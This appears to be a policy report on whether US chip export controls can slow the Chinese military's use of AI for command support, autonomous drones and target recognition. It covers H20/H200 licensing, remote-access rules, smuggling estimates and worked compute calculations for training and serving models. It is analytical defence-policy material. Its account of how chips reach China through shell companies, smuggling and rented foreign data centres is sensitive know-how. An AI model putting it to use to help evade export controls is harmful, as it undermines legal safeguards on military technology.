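# Compute Limits and the Chinese Military's Use of AI in Command, Autonomy and Target Recognition

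## What does China's military want from AI, and what is compute?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, including the navy, air force and rocket force. Since at least 2017, its leaders have seen artificial intelligence (AI) as a way to catch up with the United States military. The strongest AI models need large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best of these. Since 2022, the US government has restricted their sale to China, partly to slow the PLA's use of AI. How well the restrictions can do this depends on what the PLA wants AI to do and how much computing each task takes.

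### Three stages that overlap

Chinese military writing divides modernization into the stages of mechanization (advanced machinery and equipment), informatization (networks, information systems and data) and intelligentization (AI and other new technologies). A howitzer on a tracked chassis is mechanized. A data link that brings it target coordinates from a drone makes it informatized, and software that finds the target in the drone's video and suggests which howitzer should fire makes it intelligentized. The PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" to mean war in which AI is used throughout weapons, command, intelligence and logistics.

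The third stage, intelligentization, became official policy in steps, so sources date it differently. Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed it up in a speech to the Communist Party's 2017 congress (Bresnick, 2024, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*). NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, dates the proposal of "intelligentized warfare" to 2019. Xi first named intelligentization as a guideline for the whole force in July 2020, according to the newsletter Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. That November the party's Central Committee wrote it into its proposals for the next five-year plan, alongside mechanization (an aim since the 1950s) and informatization (since the 1990s). The PLA's goal for 2027, its centenary year, is to speed up the "integrated development" of all three. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 repeats this formula.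 According to Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, it also includes defence items that no earlier plan under Xi contained, including unmanned and intelligent warfare and the development of data resources.

The stages overlap on purpose. China's defence ministry declared mechanization "basically accomplished" only on 26 November 2020, three weeks after the third stage had appeared in the party's published proposals. Informatization was still under way. That month, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences admitted, in remarks translated by Pekingnology, that intelligent development had "just started" and that the two earlier stages were not sufficient. The researcher still saw an opportunity, because China's technological gap was smaller in this military revolution than in previous, Western-led ones. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military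 Commission (the body that commands the PLA), has called intelligentization a rare chance to overtake competitors "on the curve".

This plan is risky because AI tools for a headquarters need sensors to supply data and networks to carry it. A force that starts the third stage before finishing the second may have the software but not the data it needs. The PLA's progress is also hard to judge because, as Bresnick notes, it has published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and its definitions of the term are deliberately vague.

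### Why speed and information matter so much to the PLA

PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war and holds that success on land, at sea or in the air depends on "information dominance", which means knowing more than the enemy and denying the enemy information. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, connects this belief to two warfighting concepts. "System destruction warfare" means paralysing an opponent by striking the nodes that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts, instead of wearing down its ships and brigades one at a time. "Multi-domain precision warfare" covers how to find and hit those nodes. The US Department of War's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the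 People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), describes it as the PLA's core operational concept. A single network would join sensors and headquarters, AI would process the sensor data, and commanders would use the results to find weak points in the American force and concentrate power against them.

Speed matters because targets move. A warship steaming at 30 knots can be 30 nautical miles from where a satellite saw it an hour ago. American officers describe combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, an idea they take from the air force colonel John Boyd. The side that completes the loop faster acts on fresher information, and Chinese defence writers expect AI to shorten the loop.

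They also expect it to relieve a problem that informatization created. In December 2020, an article in the PLA's newspaper complained of an "information explosion", in which true and false data accumulate faster than anyone can make use of them, and argued that the methods of the first two stages could not fix it. The volume of data has grown since then. By the Department of War's count, China launched 67 satellites capable of surveillance or reconnaissance in 2024, bringing its total above 500. Human analysts can look at only a fraction of what these satellites send back.

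The PLA has not fought a war in decades, and its leaders doubt their officers' judgement. Probasco and colleagues argue that this makes software for commanders more attractive to the PLA than to most militaries, because it could compensate for weak officers. The lack of combat experience also leaves the theory untested. Although the doctrine is enthusiastic about AI, many of the Chinese experts whom Bresnick read worry that untrustworthy AI could hit friendly forces, kill civilians or escalate a crisis.

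### Three uses of military AI

Much of the public detail on what the PLA wants comes from procurement notices, which are published requests for goods or services. They show what a unit asked for, not what it received or now uses. Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024, with requests ranging from deepfake generators to weather prediction. Three uses matter most for the question of chips.

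The first is support for command and control, the work of directing forces. Suppose a group of foreign warships changes course. A tool at headquarters gathers the reports, estimates where the ships will be in six hours and proposes a few responses, with the aircraft and fuel each would need. The commander picks one, or none. This kind of software is called a decision-support system. In one notice, the PLA sought help for operational-level commanders in planning their response to "major international and domestic events". In another, it sought a system that could control more than 80 airborne assets at once over more than 200 miles. Large language models can also support command and control. They learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise, write code and plan. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes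 a passage in which the Pentagon lists question-answering for military decision-making among the models' uses.

An autonomous system is a drone, vehicle or vessel that carries out part of its task without a person steering it. A reconnaissance drone, for example, might take off under a pilot's control, lose its radio link to jamming, fly the rest of its route alone and return with its pictures. The PLA newspaper's 2020 article described levels of autonomy ranging from direct human operation, through modes in which a human assists or authorises the machine, to full autonomy and finally to machines that adapt by themselves. Chinese products seem to be at the lower levels. The Department of War judged that the unmanned systems Chinese firms advertised as AI-enabled in 2024 generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, pilot them remotely or provide extensive inputs.

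Target recognition means finding and classifying objects in sensor data. For example, software might take a satellite image of the sea, draw a box around a grey shape and label it "destroyer", usually with a confidence score. PLA units have also asked for software that identifies submarines from sonar. American doctrine breaks targeting into six steps, from finding an object to assessing the damage after a strike. Most of the targeting notices that Probasco and colleagues found concern the early steps of finding, identifying and tracking.

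In practice these uses overlap. A drone may carry its own recognition software, and a headquarters tool depends on the accuracy of the labels it receives. It still helps to distinguish the uses, because command tools run in a data centre, autonomy software runs in the vehicle, and target recognition can run in either.

### Compute, chips and models

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very long series of multiplications and additions. It takes an input, such as a satellite image, in the form of numbers and combines them with its weights, the internal numbers that hold everything it has learned. The result is more numbers that stand for an answer, such as "destroyer, 92 per cent".

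Training is the computation that sets a model's weights. The developer shows the model an image with a known label, measures how wrong the model's answer is and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this for every image in the collection, often many times over. Inference is running the finished model on a new image. Each inference takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but one is needed for every image, question or decision for as long as the model is in service.

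Compute is the computing power available to train or run AI models. It depends on how many chips there are, how good they are and how long they run, so a thousand chips running for a month do roughly as much work as two thousand of the same chips running for two weeks. AI models require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor does varied tasks quickly, one after another, while an AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend, does many multiplications at once. Official documents often call these chips "AI accelerators" or "graphics processing units" (GPUs), the latter because their design grew out of chips for drawing computer graphics.

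Inference can also happen outside a data centre, on a small processor inside a drone, vehicle or sensor. This is called on-board computing, or edge computing. The machine's limits on weight, power and heat restrict how large a model the processor can run. But the machine needs no radio link to use the model, so an enemy cannot cut off its access by jamming.

A military unit can use a model without having trained it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Many versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of language models, are open-weight. A unit that downloads one needs only enough chips for inference, plus some more if it wants to adapt the model with its own data.

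### The argument for limits, and the doubts

The argument for export controls, which ban chip sales to China or require a licence for them, has two steps. With fewer or weaker chips, Chinese developers train weaker models, or train equally good ones later, and can run them for fewer users at once. Because the PLA draws on those developers through a policy called military-civil fusion, its own tools also arrive later or work less well. The Department of War's finding that limited access to high-performance chips was still constraining China's AI sector in 2024 supports the first step. Probasco and colleagues defend both steps. They warn that looser controls would make it easier for the PLA to build and field AI, and they cite notices in which PLA units request chips from Nvidia and AMD, or models trained on American hardware, including DeepSeek's. These notices are good evidence that PLA units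 want American chips, but weaker evidence that the units would have lost much capability without them.

The PLA may need few chips. Many of the procurement notices are for small sums, with deadlines of three to six months, and some are only for a narrow tool that sharpens a weak sensor signal. A national chip shortage could hurt the companies competing to train the largest models without affecting projects like these, especially if the state gave the military priority.

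The PLA may still get its chips. The Department of War describes Chinese efforts to stockpile chips, buy them through shell companies, make them at home, get more performance from inferior ones, and acquire foreign chip designs and talent.

Something other than chips may be holding the PLA back. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles that discuss barriers to military AI and found concerns about collecting and managing military data, building high-end sensors, maintaining communications in a major war, testing new systems properly and being able to trust them. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a later article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, reports that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it would need, such as classified images of military platforms and the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons.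 More chips would not supply these datasets, though they could help to simulate some of them. Tang adds that civilian firms still struggle to get into defence work after years of reforms meant to let them in.

The journal articles are a poor guide to the chip shortage because they date from 2020 to 2022, and the first broad American controls on AI chips came only in October 2022. A military's constraints can also change, and one that fixes the problems with its data and networks may only then discover that it is short of chips.

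## How tight are the limits on China's compute?

China buys American AI chips, makes its own and smuggles in others, and its companies rent chips in other countries. The United States has restricted all of these routes since 2022, but it has more than once reopened sales it had stopped. In 2026 the Chinese government also held back purchases.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

The first broad American controls, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for arithmetic performance and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Regulators now measure arithmetic performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022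 arithmetic threshold was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, just under that of the older A100.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. Slow links hurt performance most when thousands of chips train one model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. A job that fits on a few chips loses much less. Chinese companies bought about 790,000 A800s and H800s before the United States closed the gap, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

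The October 2023 rules dropped the test for the speed of links between chips and added a test of TPP relative to the chip's area, to stop designers from avoiding the limits by splitting one large chip into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, roughly a seventh of the H100's. This made it a weak chip for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good for inference. A language model has to read its weights from memory again for each new piece of text it writes, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer.

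In April 2025 the US government effectively banned the H20 too. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, supported keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but argued that this step went too far, citing Nvidia's reported $5.5 billion loss (ITIF, 2025). The government relented that summer.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but it never took effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts of the earlier guidance still applied.

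### The H200 licences, and Beijing's own limits

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the United States was to receive 25 per cent of the proceeds. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

The rule that put this into practice appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Until then, officials had worked from a "presumption of denial", meaning that they would normally refuse a licence. They now judge each application separately if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 fits easily, and AMD's MI325X only just does. An exporter must also meet several conditions:

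- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- The transaction may not break the existing bans on military users and uses.
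- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and certain other countries.

Chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China because of the laboratory test, and the US government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when they enter the country. A Chinese company can apply for H200s for a data centre in China, but officials still presume denial if it wants them for a data centre abroad. The ban on military users depends heavily on the buyer's honesty. A separate problem is whether anyone can keep a civilian company's chips from serving the PLA.

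Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then Beijing, which wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology, was at least partly responsible for holding them back. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China began approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August, but required each company to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten companies, each reportedly for up to 100,000 chips.

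As a result, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland, which may be why the chips stopped there. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. It said it was no longer shipping any, but gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

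These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, and an H200 sells for several times that. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock as sales or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. If the estimate is right, the stock equals about four million H20s by TPP, and Beijing could let it into the mainland by reversing its own decision. Part of China's shortage in late 2026 therefore came from Beijing's choice to keep these chips out.

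### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often legally rent it from an operator outside China. The operator, in Malaysia for example, would buy Nvidia servers, and the Chinese company's engineers would send their data and code over the internet and receive the trained model back. In *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August that a US agency was mapping this trade after the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, had drawn attention to it.

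The new rule took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, far fewer than the tens of thousands used to train a leading model. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

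The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. A data centre that was serving such customers before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face export restrictions. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient has an American parent and the seller files reports. Chip factories outside the United States face stricter checks before they make advanced processors for Chinese designers. The bureau gives military reasons for these measures, including the use of AI to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons".

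The rule still exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users, although they run on the same kinds of chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company may also still build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. The rule is only weeks old, and the first signs of its effect come from press reports cited in the article. They say that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

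### How many chips China smuggles

Smuggling is harder to measure. Typically, a company in an intermediary country orders servers as if for its own use and then sends them on. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December that such diversion had probably happened. In late November the Commerce Department had added seven South-East Asian firms to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

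Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues rely partly on customs data. China records imports of servers from Taiwan worth 75 times the value that Taiwan records sending to China. This mismatch is weak evidence on its own, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first shipped them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of a machine full of AI chips and far too much for an ordinary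 one. On this basis, they estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They think even more chips reach China through the United States, but they share the data behind that claim only with paying customers. Because SemiAnalysis sells these estimates, outsiders cannot fully check them, although the price evidence is public and hard to explain otherwise.

Reuters has separately found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects that use restricted chips. By either figure, smuggling now looks too large to treat as negligible in estimates of China's compute.

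### What holds back Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. CSIS projected that Huawei would produce a total of 1.9 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2024 and 2025. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026 and that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, was aiming for about 500,000 AI chips that year. The 2026 figures are plans and don't measure how many chips customers received.

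Chinese factories did not necessarily make all of Huawei's earlier chips, either. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactured the first Ascend 910 in 2019, before American sanctions cut Huawei off. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes a "secret pipeline" through which TSMC's chips continued to reach China. Some of the Ascends in the CSIS total may therefore be poor evidence of what China can produce alone.

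Manufacturing is the first difficulty. The best factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells and that China cannot buy. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength. To print a fine pattern, it splits the pattern into several coarser ones and exposes the silicon once for each. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which surprised many experts. But every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so a factory gets fewer working chips from the same equipment. CSIS cites an allegation that Huawei was testing a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine and hoped for volume manufacturing by 2027.

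An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron have made nearly all of the world's supply, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Even unrestricted buyers struggle to get enough. If SMIC made more processors, Huawei would still need enough memory to go with them.

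Software makes it harder for China both to design chips and to use them. Engineers design chips with specialised programs that turn a circuit into manufacturing instructions, and American firms lead in these. Huawei is trying to develop replacements, but CSIS notes that it has to start almost from scratch. To use Huawei's chips, developers have to move their code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent. This can take a team months, though they have to do much of the work only once.

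China's finished AI chips are still well behind Nvidia's. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, with a possible gap of 17 times by 2027, and credits export controls for much of the gap. He says the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei began selling in 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Huawei can make up for some of this by linking more chips into one system and using more electricity, which China has the capacity to supply. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as the leader in energy but judge that the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors.

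### How large is the gap?

CSIS forecast that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times China's 4.6 million. The Chinese total consists of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei chips.

This count overstates China's compute in some ways and understates it in others. It counts every chip equally, although by TPP the 1.9 million H20s amount to fewer than 300,000 H100s. It also includes expected H20 deliveries, which the ban of April 2025 interrupted. But it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If Nanos and colleagues are right, smuggling alone would add roughly a fifth to the number of chips, and more than that to the computing power, since smugglers have little reason to smuggle weak chips.

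*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, projects how the computing power installed in the United States would compare with all that is available to Chinese companies under two American policies. On the transactional path, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. On the enforcement path, it shuts down smuggling and unlicensed rental and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute.

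| Path | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In the near term, policy makes the larger difference. Enforcement would raise the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6 to 12, leaving Chinese companies with about 8 per cent of the American total. By 2030, China's chip factories matter more. Strict enforcement against a successful Chinese chip industry gives the same ratio, 5, as a permissive policy towards an unsuccessful one. Rhodium Group expects something in between, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will probably keep Washington from committing to either strict enforcement or a permissive policy.

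China's supply of compute can grow even as the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises. If American compute quadrupled while the ratio went from 6 to 12, China's compute would double. The ratio matters to a company racing to build the world's best model, but a military that wants to run a particular program needs a certain amount of compute, however much the other side has.

Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, attributed the compute shortage at Chinese AI labs to both export controls and limited money. Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would buy far fewer chips than American ones.

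CSIS also doubts that national totals are the right measure. It argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up. When the paper appeared, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, and China had many times that number in total. CSIS thought that China could gather enough for clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips and possibly a million, and that the controls would begin to constrain China only around 2030, when a single leading model might need millions. The argument seems sound about hardware, but Chinese companies own most of these chips and compete with one another. To pool them, Beijing would have to take computing power away from businesses that use it every day. A national network launched in 2022 is meant to share computing across the country, but its target for 2025 was modest by the standards of the American labs.

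### The military's share

None of these estimates separates the PLA's compute from the rest of China's, and the PLA does not publish a figure. The American rules do not depend on one because, apart from the ban on military users, they sort customers mainly by where a company has its headquarters. They therefore restrict China's whole supply to limit the military's share.

Even a small share of China's chips could be useful to the military. One per cent of the 4.6 million chips in the CSIS forecast is 46,000. According to the same paper, OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 in 2023. The comparison is rough because many of the Chinese chips are weaker than the ones OpenAI used, but it suggests that a military with first claim on that one per cent could train a model of GPT-4's class, and that it would need far fewer chips to run models others had trained. But a PLA unit that had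 to wait behind Alibaba and ByteDance, or that could not put secret data on a commercial company's machines, might be short of compute even if the national total doubled.

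## How could a shortage of compute slow a military AI system?

A military AI system can use computing power in five ways: to train a large general model, to adapt that model to military data, to run it in a data centre, to test the system or train it by trial and error in a simulator, and to run it on a small processor aboard a drone or vehicle. Few systems use all five. The amount of computing needed differs between these steps by a factor of a million or more, so a shortage that stops one may not affect another.

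### Counting the operations

In what follows, an operation is one multiplication or addition, and a parameter is one of the model's weights. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average a little shorter than an English word. Three formulas cover most of the arithmetic, the first two of which come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

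- Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Inference operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens read or written
- Memory for the weights = all parameters × bytes per parameter

To process a token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Training also requires calculating which way to shift each weight. This takes about four more operations per weight, bringing the total to about six for each token.

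Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called the active ones, to process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the 37 billion, but memory has to hold all 671 billion, at two bytes each for 16-bit numbers or half a byte for 4-bit ones.

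The formulas are approximate. They leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, so they underestimate the computation needed for very long documents. Chips never reach their advertised peak speed, so each example below assumes a percentage of "use", the share of that peak the chip achieves. The examples use round numbers and do not describe any real system.

### Training a model from scratch

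Suppose a detector that finds ships in satellite images needs 100 billion operations per image, and its developer trains it by going through 100,000 labelled images 100 times. Training takes about three times as many operations per image as running the model, so the total is 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Nvidia lists a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for its A100 chip. At 40 per cent of that peak, one A100 would finish the training in about seven hours.

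DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations by the first formula, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly a million times as many as the detector needed. One A100 would take more than 800 years to do this. DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days of continuous use.

Training the detector would take little compute even under much harsher assumptions. If the model needed ten times as much compute per image, used ten times as many images, and the developer trained 100 versions before choosing one, the total would rise 10,000-fold to 3 × 10²² operations. That is four weeks' work for 100 A100s, and about 1 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A chip shortage would have to be severe to matter to an organisation training ship detectors.

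A shortage of compute would first delay the training of a large general model. With a quarter of its cluster, DeepSeek would have needed about 227 days to train its model, assuming the smaller cluster worked as efficiently. The alternative is to use less compute and accept a weaker model. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is proportional to compute raised to the power of –0.05 when the developer allocates the compute well. Cutting compute to a tenth therefore raises the loss by about 12 per cent. There is no formula for how much less useful this would make the model at a headquarters, and a modest rise in loss can be harmless for one task and ruinous for another.

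A shortage of chips may also cause delay well before the final training run, because a laboratory with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU hours exclude earlier research and trial experiments.

Better methods can make up for some of the missing chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with 49 billion active parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ training operations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with 16 billion active parameters when generating text, trained on 45 trillion tokens, or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In DeepSeek's own tests, the two models performed roughly equally in knowledge, reasoning and coding before the final stages of training, so the company got similar ability with less than half the computation.

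A larger number of worse chips can also do the job, but they use more power and space, as FDD (2025), a Washington institute that favours the controls, emphasises. A state can choose to accept that for a military project. Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei's chips were already used in training V4, although nobody outside the companies knows to what extent.

How far efficiency can make up for a shortage of compute depends on the developer's goal. Rasser, an analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief, argues that developers at the frontier need both and cannot substitute one for the other. This seems right when developers are competing to build the best model, since rivals with more chips can adopt the same efficient methods. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro's strongest mode trailed the best American models in reasoning by three to six months. But a military that needs only a fixed level of performance can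 reach it with fewer chips after each gain in efficiency.

### Adapting a model to military data

A unit that starts from a finished model skips nearly all the computing needed to train one. The later stages of DeepSeek-V3's training, which taught it to follow instructions and reason in a useful format, took 5,000 of the total 2.788 million chip-hours, or less than 0.2 per cent. Sixteen H800 chips could have completed those stages in 13 days.

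Suppose a unit wants to train a 70-billion-parameter model further on 100 million tokens of its own documents, the equivalent of several hundred books. The first formula gives 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40 per cent of that peak would finish the training in under two hours.

Memory is the tighter limit. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for every parameter, and a common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter. By that rule, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, the memory of fourteen H100s. Techniques that freeze the original weights and train a small addition need far less. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s to work with models of 70 billion and 32 billion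 parameters.

But the 0.2 per cent figure is from 2024, and adaptation has grown since. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, partly by trial and error, and then combined them into one. A military developer who wanted to adapt a model in the same way for a task such as air defence planning would need much more than 16 chips.

War could also suddenly raise demand for compute. Carroll (2026), a US Space Force major writing about American forces, argues in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan for an AI chip crisis* that updating a modern model often takes thousands of chips, and that access to more of them could cut the time to retrain a critical model from weeks to days. Carroll gives no calculation, but the claim holds for heavy retraining. If an update takes a tenth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, 3,000 H100s at 40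 per cent utilisation would need about three days, and 300 would need about a month. The claim is badly wrong for the ship detector, because one A100 could repeat its whole training overnight.

A unit short of chips could adapt a smaller model and, for many purposes, lose little performance. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the general point that smaller models gain value as people adopt them for specific applications, even if they were not built with the most advanced chips. Instead of adapting a model, the unit could paste the relevant documents into each question. This avoids training but increases the compute needed for every answer.

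### Running a model for a headquarters

Six H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed could serve a headquarters of 1,000 staff who each use a million tokens a day, input and output combined, on a 70-billion-parameter model. At 140 billion operations per token, those billion tokens require 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations a day, or 1.6 × 10¹⁵ a second. Even a single user would need two H100s, because the model's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than one chip can hold.

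The headquarters could need much more compute if it uses agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, calling other programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next, often without human supervision. If agents increase use a hundredfold, the headquarters would need about 550 H100s. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chips for ordinary use | Chips if agents multiply use by 100 |
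|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6 | 550 |
| 250,000 tokens per person instead of a million | 2 | 140 |
| 10 per cent use instead of 30 | 17 | 1,640 |
| Huawei 910C chips at 60 per cent of an H100's speed | 10 | 910 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with nine tokens read for each one written | 5 | 70 |

The quarter of a million tokens is what a heavy civilian user with a top-level paid account might consume in a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). The figures for 10 per cent use and for Huawei's chip come from Somala's *Ban the H20*. In the last row, the model activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes. One chip could do the arithmetic in ordinary use, but holding the model's 748 billion parameters in memory would take five, even at half a byte each.

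The base case also spreads the work evenly over 24 hours. Agents can work through the night, but if the staff did all the work in eight hours, they would need three times as many chips or would have to wait.

Chips run at such low rates because of memory. For each token a model writes, the chip has to fetch the model's weights and its record of the conversation. Somala estimates that chips typically use about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, against 30 to 50 per cent in training, and concludes that even older chips remain good for inference. Arithmetic matters more when a model reads, because it can process many tokens at once. DeepSeek reports that agents are increasing the share of reading in its workload. If arithmetic were the only limit, the agents in the base case would need about 3,600 H20s to replace the 550 H100s. The H20 therefore looks like a much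 better substitute for the H100 when answering staff officers' questions than when running agents that read thousands of reports.

Software is also easing the memory problem. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash stores the main part of the conversation record in 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens take less than a gigabyte. The same record would have taken nearly 400 gigabytes in DeepSeek's first model.

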